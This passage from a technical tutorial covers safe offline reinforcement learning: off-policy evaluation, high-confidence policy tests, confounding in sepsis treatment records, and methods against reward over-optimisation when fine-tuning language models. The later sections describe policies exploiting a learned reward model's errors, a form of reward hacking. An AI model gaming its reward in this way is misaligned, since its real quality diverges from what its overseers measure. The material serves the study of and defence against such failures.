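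Their explanation is that a pessimistic agent has an incentive to stay in situations that the data cover, whatever the rewards are. Suppose every reward in the server-room log is zero, and the operators' controllers never let the room overheat. The log then contains no hot states, so a pessimistic learner gives them low values and keeps the room cool, even though the rewards don't favor doing so. If a careless controller had produced a log with many hot states, the same learner would have no incentive to avoid them.

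The effect therefore depends on how people collected the data. It is strongest when bad behaviour cuts a run short, as when a walking robot falls, because longer runs then contribute more records and the data mostly show good behaviour. For a user whose reward function may contain mistakes, this is a reason for more pessimism, provided the existing policy is competent. However, a high benchmark score on such a dataset doesn't prove that the algorithm learned anything from the rewards.

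## Testing a candidate policy before deployment

None of the deep offline methods gives the probability that the new policy will beat the old one, so selection can be a separate step, with a statistical test used after training to determine whether the candidate replaces the baseline. Unlike SPIBB, which builds caution into training, such a test is applied only to the finished policy and works the same way whatever algorithm produced it. The test is difficult because the data come from the behaviour policy, so it requires off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data that another produced.

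### Importance sampling

The most common approach, importance sampling, gives extra weight to the recorded runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. Let $P_e(\tau)$ be the probability of a run $\tau$ under the candidate $\pi_e$, $P_b(\tau)$ its probability under the behaviour policy, and $G(\tau)$ its return. Then

$$\rho(\pi_e) = \sum_\tau P_e(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_e(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau)$$

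The right-hand side is an average over runs of the behaviour policy, which is what the log contains. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight of a run is

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is the mean of $w(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over the recorded runs, and it needs no model of the environment.

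For example, suppose a treatment has two steps, and at each step doctors give an old dose 80% of the time and a new dose 20% of the time. The candidate gives the new dose 60% of the time. Each new dose multiplies a run's weight by $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and each old dose multiplies it by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. A typical log of 100 runs might look like this:

| Doses | Runs | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
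|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, new | 4 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| New, old | 16 | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Old, new | 16 | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Old, old | 64 | 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 35 | | 55 |

The doctors succeeded in 35% of runs, and the candidate policy's estimated success rate is 55%. This estimate is unbiased as long as the doctors sometimes take every action the candidate might take. But three runs account for nearly half of it, and if one of them had failed, the estimate would have been 46%.

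### How the variance grows with the horizon

In this example, the weights always average 1, but their variance is 1 for one step, 3 for two steps and $2^H - 1$ for $H$ steps. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the error of the estimate can grow just as fast. In their problem, the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it chooses the first of two actions $H$ times in a row. The candidate always does this, while the behaviour policy chooses at random. A recorded run matches the candidate with probability $1/2^H$ and then gets a weight of $2^H$. All other runs get a weight of zero. With $n$ runs, the variance of the estimate is $(2^H - 1)/n$, which gives the following requirements:

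| Steps | Share of runs that match | Weight of a matching run | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 102,300 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 105 million |

Researchers have developed several refinements. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions cannot affect it:

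$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^{(i)} \prod_{u=1}^{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_u^{(i)} \mid s_u^{(i)})}{\pi_b(a_u^{(i)} \mid s_u^{(i)})}$$

This helps when rewards arrive throughout a run, but not when the only reward comes at the end.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. If the log above contained six runs with two new doses and only 62 with two old ones, and every run succeeded, the ordinary estimate would be an impossible 117.5%, while the weighted one would be 100%. But the weighted estimate has some bias. In the problem of Guo and colleagues, it is 0 until the log contains a matching run and exactly right afterward. With ten steps and 500 runs, about 61% of logs contain no match, so the estimate for even the best possible policy would usually be 0. Guo and colleagues prove that this method can also need exponentially many runs.

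Doubly robust estimators start from the values that an estimated model predicts and use importance weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, each record contributes

$$\sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s)\,\hat{Q}(s,a') + \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\big(r - \hat{Q}(s,a)\big)$$

If the model is good, the correction is small and so is the variance. But Guo and colleagues note that over long horizons, such estimators either still have high variance or rely almost entirely on the model, with whatever bias it has.

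The horizon matters less if the policies make fewer separate choices. Guo and colleagues show that when both policies choose among the same fixed routines of at least $J$ steps each, the worst-case variance grows as $2^{H/J}$ instead of $2^H$. With 20 steps and five-step routines, that is $2^4$ instead of $2^{20}$. They also propose dropping the ratios for early actions that have little effect on a later reward. In a simulated task with 50 nearly independent parts, dropping these ratios reduced the mean squared error by at least a factor of ten.

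### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate of 55% against a baseline of 35% is not enough to justify a switch, since luck could explain the difference. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, require a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance to reach a threshold $\rho_-$, which is usually the baseline's performance. Their algorithm has four steps:

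1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for the policy with the highest estimated performance, among those likely to pass the coming test. If no policy seems likely to pass, take the one with the highest predicted bound.
3. Calculate a lower bound on this candidate's performance from the test set, at a confidence level of $1-\delta$.
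4. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

The search may badly overfit the training set, but this cannot invalidate the test, because the test runs are not used to choose the candidate.

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the bound. The first, which they take from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), limits the influence of a few huge weights. After scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1, let $X_i$ be the weighted return of run $i$, and replace it with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for some cap $c$. With $n$ test runs and a sample variance of $s^2$ for the capped values, the bound is

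$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

Capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to calculate the bound.

The second is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. The third is the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the average varies. Neither has an exact guarantee, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe", but they need much less data. If the two-dose example kept the same proportions as the log grew, the 95% bounds (with $c = 9$, the largest possible weight) would be:

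| Test runs | Capped bound | t-test bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 0 | 0.29 |
| 200 | below 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the candidate would pass the t-test after 200 runs. It would still fail under the capped bound after 1,000 runs, although it is better by 20 percentage points and the task has only two steps.

Thomas and colleagues also checked how often each bound is wrong, using random numbers with a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. In 100,000 trials at each sample size from 20 to 2,000, the capped bound never exceeded the true mean, although a 95% bound may do so 5% of the time. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%.

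### Experiments with the test

One benchmark was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 50 recorded runs, the version with the capped bound never changed the policy in 100 trials. It found improvements with 900 runs, and all three versions found an optimal policy with 5,000.

The researchers also ran the algorithm repeatedly, using each approved policy to collect the next batch of data. With the bootstrap, this version could guarantee an improvement after as few as 50 runs. After 200 runs, the repeated version with the t-test or the bootstrap reached an average performance of 0.7 to 0.86 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with about 0.6 for a single round on 200 runs. Better policies produce data that are more informative about other good policies, so the bounds get tighter.

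The digital-marketing task was to choose advertisements for visitors to a website, using data from a Fortune 20 company. The algorithm collected batches of 50 to 500 runs, and the researchers measured each policy on 20,000 simulated runs. All versions found improvements at 95% confidence within a few thousand runs, the bootstrap first and the capped bound last.

In Mountain Car, each version wrongly approved a policy in less than 0.6% of cases, well below the permitted 5%. No version wrongly approved a policy in the marketing task or in a small gridworld. The marketing result is weak evidence because each version had only ten trials, and a method that fails 5% of the time would make no errors in ten trials about 60% of the time. Thomas and colleagues set $\rho_-$ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate.

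### Algorithms that may return no solution

A policy can beat the baseline on average return and still do more of something the user wants to prevent. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the user define the undesirable behaviour separately from the objective. An algorithm $a$ that receives data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$ must satisfy

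$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $g$ is positive if the solution behaves in the way the user wants to avoid. The paper calls such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. There can be several constraints, each with its own $\delta$. As before, the algorithm selects a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the other, and it returns "no solution found" if the candidate fails. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which $g$ is the threshold $\rho_-$ minus the policy's performance.

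The main example in reinforcement learning is a calculator that recommends how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. The constraint was that a new policy must not increase low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The researchers used a detailed simulator of human metabolism and ran 200 trials. A standard algorithm often chose policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it began to find improvements with one to five months of data. (Strictly, it was "quasi-Seldonian", because its test used approximations like the t-test's.)

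Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same kind of test to formal safety requirements. In one example, a cart must move a balanced pole under a hanging obstacle without letting the pole fall. Each requirement has a cost of 1 whenever the agent violates it and 0 otherwise, so the user only has to recognise a violation, without having to choose a reward penalty for it. None of these tests protects against harmful behaviour that the user has not defined.

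### Many candidates and one test set

The guarantee covers one test of one candidate. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates that are no better than the baseline and gives each a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false approval would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If each test has a 5% error rate and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one error is 64% with 20 candidates and above 99.99% with 200. Tests on the same records are not independent, so the true probability for 20 candidates could be higher or lower than 64%. The only general upper limit is the sum of the separate error rates, which is 100% for 20 candidates.

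One solution is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. Testing each of the 20 at the 0.25% level keeps the total below 5%, but a t-test on a large sample then needs about 2.9 times as many runs for the same margin. The other solution, which Thomas and colleagues use, is to choose a single candidate before looking at the test set.

Repeated rounds of testing have the same problem. The 2015 paper gave the probability of any false approval over $k$ rounds as at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this limit to $k\delta$, which reaches 1 after 20 rounds at the 5% level and so guarantees nothing. The experiments also reused old test runs in later rounds, although those runs had influenced which policy the algorithm tried next. Strictly, the guarantee for the capped bound then holds only until the first change of policy.

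### Choosing settings offline

The same reasoning applies to hyperparameters, such as the strength of CQL's penalty. An offline user can't tune them in the true environment, but can treat each setting as a way to produce a candidate. A simple procedure is to divide the log into three parts, train one policy per setting on the first, estimate the policies' performance on the second and test only the best one on the third. Because of the optimizer's curse, the winner's estimate on the second part will usually be too high. This does not affect the final test, which uses new records. A poor ranking mostly makes that test more likely to reject the candidate. Each run must stay within one part of the log, since steps from the same run are not independent.

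High-confidence policy improvement has a setting of this kind, which limits how far the candidate may move from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the candidate's probability for that action must be between 20% and 70%. To choose $\alpha$, the algorithm divides the training set into up to 20 parts. For each value of $\alpha$, it optimises a policy on all the parts but one, evaluates the policy on the remaining part, and repeats this for every part. In Mountain Car, this cross-validation allowed the version with the capped bound to find improvements with 400 runs instead of 900. Setting aside a test set is a drawback when records are scarce, because the learner cannot train on those runs.

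### When the records mislead the test

These tests assume the state includes everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Suppose half the patients in a log are severely ill, but the records don't show which half. A drug raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 40% to 60% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 10% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones.

| Policy | Survival in the matching records | True survival |
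|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 74% | 74% |
| Always give the drug | 64% | 78% |
| Never give the drug | 85% | 65% |

The untreated patients did better because most of them were less ill, which is an example of confounding. A larger log makes the problem worse in one respect, because it gives stronger apparent support for never giving the drug. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) stress in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that statistics alone cannot show whether the records include every confounder, which takes medical knowledge to judge.

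Importance weights also require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which are unknown when doctors made the decisions. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) notes that off-policy evaluation depends critically on how precisely these probabilities are estimated. In the two-dose example, if the new dose's true probability is 20% but the estimate is 25%, its ratio falls from 3 to 2.4. After ten new doses in a row, the run's weight would be too low by a factor of about nine.

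### The sepsis case

Sepsis treatment shows all these problems together. In 2018, Komorowski and others published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. The system learned from 48 variables in a large intensive-care database, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019). Komorowski and others claimed that its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment was close to its recommendations.

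Gottesman and colleagues, who include Komorowski, examined both kinds of evidence. They trained their own policy on records of 19,275 patients from the same database, so their results concern the methods of evaluation rather than the AI Clinician itself. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended at every step, and the rest had a weight of zero. These 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

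The researchers gave survival a value of 100 and death a value of −100, discounted by 0.95 per interval. On this scale, the doctors' policy is worth about 30. The estimators disagreed widely about the learned policy:

- Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range.
- The estimated model gave about 70. To reach that value, every patient would have to survive and the average stay would have to fall to about seven intervals.
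- A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy over the doctors', but it uses the same optimistic model.
- Weighted per-decision importance sampling showed no clear advantage for the learned policy. Its highest estimate went to a policy of never treating anyone, because the untreated patients in the log were less ill.

The finding that patients do best when their doses match a policy's recommendations is unreliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended doses, and found the expected U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. But they got similar curves when they replaced the recommendations with random doses or no treatment. This happens because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and because most of the recommended doses are so small that they look like zero on the graph.

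The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients in the log had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so options that doctors rarely tried looked better. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique that gave the same explanation. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues also found a bias against aggressive treatment and attributed it to confounding. Their method reduces the bias, marks options that are rare in the data and offers doctors several treatments instead of one.

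Even small technical choices changed the recommended treatments. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the clusters as states. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

They recommend always checking how many patients have non-zero weights and considering only policies close to what doctors already do. A policy that gives some probability to several treatments also matches more records than one that always picks a single treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out off-policy evaluation, on the grounds that an obviously bad policy of no treatment can get a very high score.

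### Staged deployment

If the logged data are not enough to determine whether a candidate policy is better, the remaining evidence has to come from using the policy carefully. The safest first stage is a silent trial, which Sharma and colleagues suggest as an alternative to off-policy evaluation. It can reveal software faults and recommendations that doctors consider dangerous, such as withholding treatment from the sickest patients. But because nobody acts on the recommendations, the trial cannot show what would have happened if doctors had followed them.

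In a small pilot, the candidate makes real decisions, so the test no longer needs importance weights. In the two-dose example, 200 runs of the candidate would give its success rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11 points for 200 runs from the old log. The difference is far larger for longer tasks. A user who plans ten rounds of testing and expansion can keep the total risk of a false approval below 5% by testing each round at the 0.5% level on new data.

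In medicine, a policy is usually first deployed as advice, which people don't always follow. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better than the doctors' original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases, a weakness that an average over all patients would hide.

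They then gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex cases with one of three types of advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw a less prescriptive type of advice. Following every simple recommendation would have given the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions, so a test of the policy alone would have underestimated how well physicians did with its help. The study measured decisions about written cases, not outcomes for patients.

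Sepsis policies have made little progress through these stages. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective. In its assessment, decision support is appropriate at this stage, but any unsupervised use would require stronger evidence. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* similarly recommends prospective evaluation of policies like the AI Clinician's before deployment.

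Monitoring has to continue after a full rollout, because every guarantee in this section assumes that future data will resemble the logged data. Thomas and colleagues point out that advertisers often retrain their policies every day because users' behaviour changes. A policy that passed its test on last year's records may no longer be better than the baseline.

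## Fine-tuning language models against a learned reward

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful or less harmful. In the simplest case, the prompt is the state and the model's whole answer is the action, so there is one decision per prompt. The language model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the baseline $\pi_b$ is the model before this stage of training.

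The values come from a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

so people prefer an answer whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time. They can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers the model could give. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, and a policy that maximises its scores moves towards the answers it overrates.

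### How over-optimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. The large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

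They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_b(a))$, averaged over prompts. For best-of-N sampling they used the formula $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gains in true reward follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-N sampling gains most at about 150 answers per prompt, where the true reward has risen by 1.0. At 60,000 answers the gain is down to 0.66. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

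The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed true reward, a higher score would still mean a higher true reward on average, though by less than the score suggests. As Gao and colleagues point out, a decline in true reward requires some other kind of error, such as a few answers with very inflated scores.

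*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons $n$. They prove that if the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting model is at most

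$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{B,\ \ln(1 + 2pn)\}}$$

where $B$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. A divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pn)$ can't raise it at all.

In the construction that nearly attains this limit, the reward model scores each answer by its expected reward given the comparisons, as in Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction. These scores are right on average for any policy, so more optimisation does no harm. The theorem therefore explains why gains level off, but not why they fall when the reward model is an ordinary network.

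The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain from best-of-N sampling grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, far more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. For the smallest reward model, $\ln n$ fitted about equally well. The researchers found each best gain by checking the true reward at many values of $N$, which a user with only the learned reward cannot do. They did not train any policies or use human labels.

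### What an average divergence permits

The standard protection is to subtract a penalty on the KL divergence from the average score:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat{r}(x,a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied this penalty, it had the same effect on the true reward as stopping the training earlier. At a given divergence, the true reward was no better with the penalty than without it, although they caution that this may depend on their settings.

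The KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so a policy can make a rare answer much more likely at little cost. The chi-squared divergence uses squared differences:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a) - \pi_b(a))^2}{\pi_b(a)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and training makes one of them more likely:

| Probability of the answer | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
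|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| From 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 4.91 |

The KL penalty is the same for both changes, but the second is riskier. The reward model was probably trained on few comparisons that include an answer with a probability of 0.1%. Even if its score for that answer is badly wrong, its mean squared error over the starting model's answers can be small.

For instance, suppose this mean squared error is 0.001 and comes entirely from overrating the answer that becomes more likely. If that answer had a probability of 50%, its score is too high by 0.045, and the new policy's average score is too high by 0.04. If it had a probability of 0.1%, its score is too high by 1, and the new policy's average is too high by 0.1. In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

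$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat{r} - r]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[(\hat{r} - r)^2\big]}$$

which comes to 0.04 and 0.10 for the two changes. The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much worse the reward model's errors can become under the new policy.

The penalties also lead to very different policies. Suppose the reward model scores the rare answer 1 and the common one 0, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The best policy gives the rare answer 96% of the time under the KL penalty and 1.1% of the time under the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty therefore prevents a serious mistake if the scores are wrong, but it gives up nearly all of the possible improvement if they are right, unless the user chooses a smaller $\lambda$.

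### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this penalty into a training method called χPO. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\pi_b(a))$ as the answer's reward and adjusts the policy until these rewards predict people's choices. χPO replaces the logarithm with

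$$\phi(z) = z + \ln z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

and clips large differences. This corresponds to using both penalties at once. In the two-answer example, the combined penalty would limit the rare answer to 0.9%.

Huang and colleagues prove that with $n$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, χPO's loss compared with a policy $c$ is at most on the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_c \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C_c = \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\frac{c(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\right]$$

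Here true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $V$ bounds the reward differences that a candidate policy can imply, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. As with other pessimistic methods, only the coverage of $c$ matters. When $c$ is the starting model, $C_c = 1$, so the theorem also limits how much worse the new model can be than the starting model.

The theorem requires the candidates to include the best policy under the combined penalty. To get this rate, the user must also choose $\lambda$ to suit $c$. If the user doesn't know $c$ in advance, the guarantee is weaker, with $C_c$ in place of $\sqrt{C_c}$.

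The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when $R = 1$ and about 22,000 when $R = 5$, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square. When two answers differ in reward by 5, people choose the better one 99.3% of the time, so a few comparisons reveal little about whether the difference is 5 or 6. The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of a single policy is no longer enough for any algorithm if preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

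They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to those of a baseline, averaged over three training runs.

| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
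| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of one pass and a penalty strength of 0.05, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that its performance drops much less at poor settings. It still got worse with four passes at the higher penalty strength, so the theorem does not rule out over-optimisation in practice.

### Pessimistic reward models and ensembles

Another approach is to make the reward estimates pessimistic. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied this in 2023 for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Their pessimistic method uses every set of weights that fits the comparisons about as well as the best-fitting set, and values each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these sets.

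According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and others showed that, given enough coverage, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds. The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for any policy that the comparisons cover well. But Huang and colleagues note that the result holds only in this linear setting and can't be applied directly to large language models.

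A practical substitute is to train several reward models and penalise answers on which they disagree, or use the lowest of their scores. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and others and by Eisenstein and others as evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and others conclude that ensembles don't eliminate it. As in control tasks, the models can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all learn to reward longer answers.

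### Pessimism when the model answers

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training of the language model, but it becomes less safe as $N$ grows. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a score of 1, while all the others get 0.5. The method then returns a bad answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens 1% of the time for $N = 10$, 63% for $N = 1{,}000$ and almost always for $N = 10{,}000$.

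*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which also samples many answers but then accepts or rejects them at random so that its output approximately follows the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, that policy gives a bad answer 0.6% of the time, and drawing more samples does not raise this limit.

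Their theorems treat the reward model as given and measure its mean squared error on the starting model's answers. In the worst case, any method that works by sampling and scoring answers loses at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C_c \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

compared with a policy $c$ whose coverage ratio $C_c$ is at least 16. For $C_c = 100$ and a typical error of 0.05, this is 0.125, however many answers the method samples. InferenceTimePessimism matches this limit up to constant factors if the user chooses $\lambda$ well, and beyond a certain point its guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows. Best-of-N sampling can match it only with a well-chosen $N$ and a stricter form of coverage, which limits the probability ratio for every answer rather than its average.

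The experiments showed the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. With several language models, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. In several cases the pessimistic method also reached a higher peak, but its main advantage is that the user doesn't have to find the right $N$.

### Risk measures for harmful answers

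All these methods maximise an average, which can hide rare harmful answers. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then limits the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. Its method, RAD, is based on first-order stochastic dominance, which here means the new model's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any quantile.

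Let $Q_b(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ be the $q$-quantiles of the starting and new models' costs, and let $w(q)$ be a weight for each quantile. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_b(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)^+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

With suitable weights, this targets the average cost, the CVaR of the cost (here the mean of the highest costs) or another spectral measure. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the improvement in the chosen measure equals this integral minus the corresponding integral over the quantiles where the new model is worse. The constraint therefore guarantees an improvement of $\kappa$ only if the new model is not worse at any quantile with nonzero weight.

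Otherwise, a model can satisfy the constraint and still become more dangerous. Suppose the starting model's cost is always 10, and the new model's is 0 for 95% of answers and 100 for the other 5%. If the weights cover the worst 10% of answers, the integral is 5, which satisfies the constraint for $\kappa = 4$. But the mean cost of the worst 10% has risen from 10 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals usually become negligible as training converges. Limiting the CVaR directly would rule out this example.

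They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each method. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe, and how often GPT-4o-mini rated each method's answers less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
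|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, weights rising as a power of $q$ | 96% | 30% | 21% |

The share of safe answers is weak evidence because it was measured with the same cost model that guided training, which could have been over-optimised. On HarmBench, the version with power weights clearly outperformed Safe RLHF, but the CVaR version's lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and its answers scored lower for helpfulness under the reward model.

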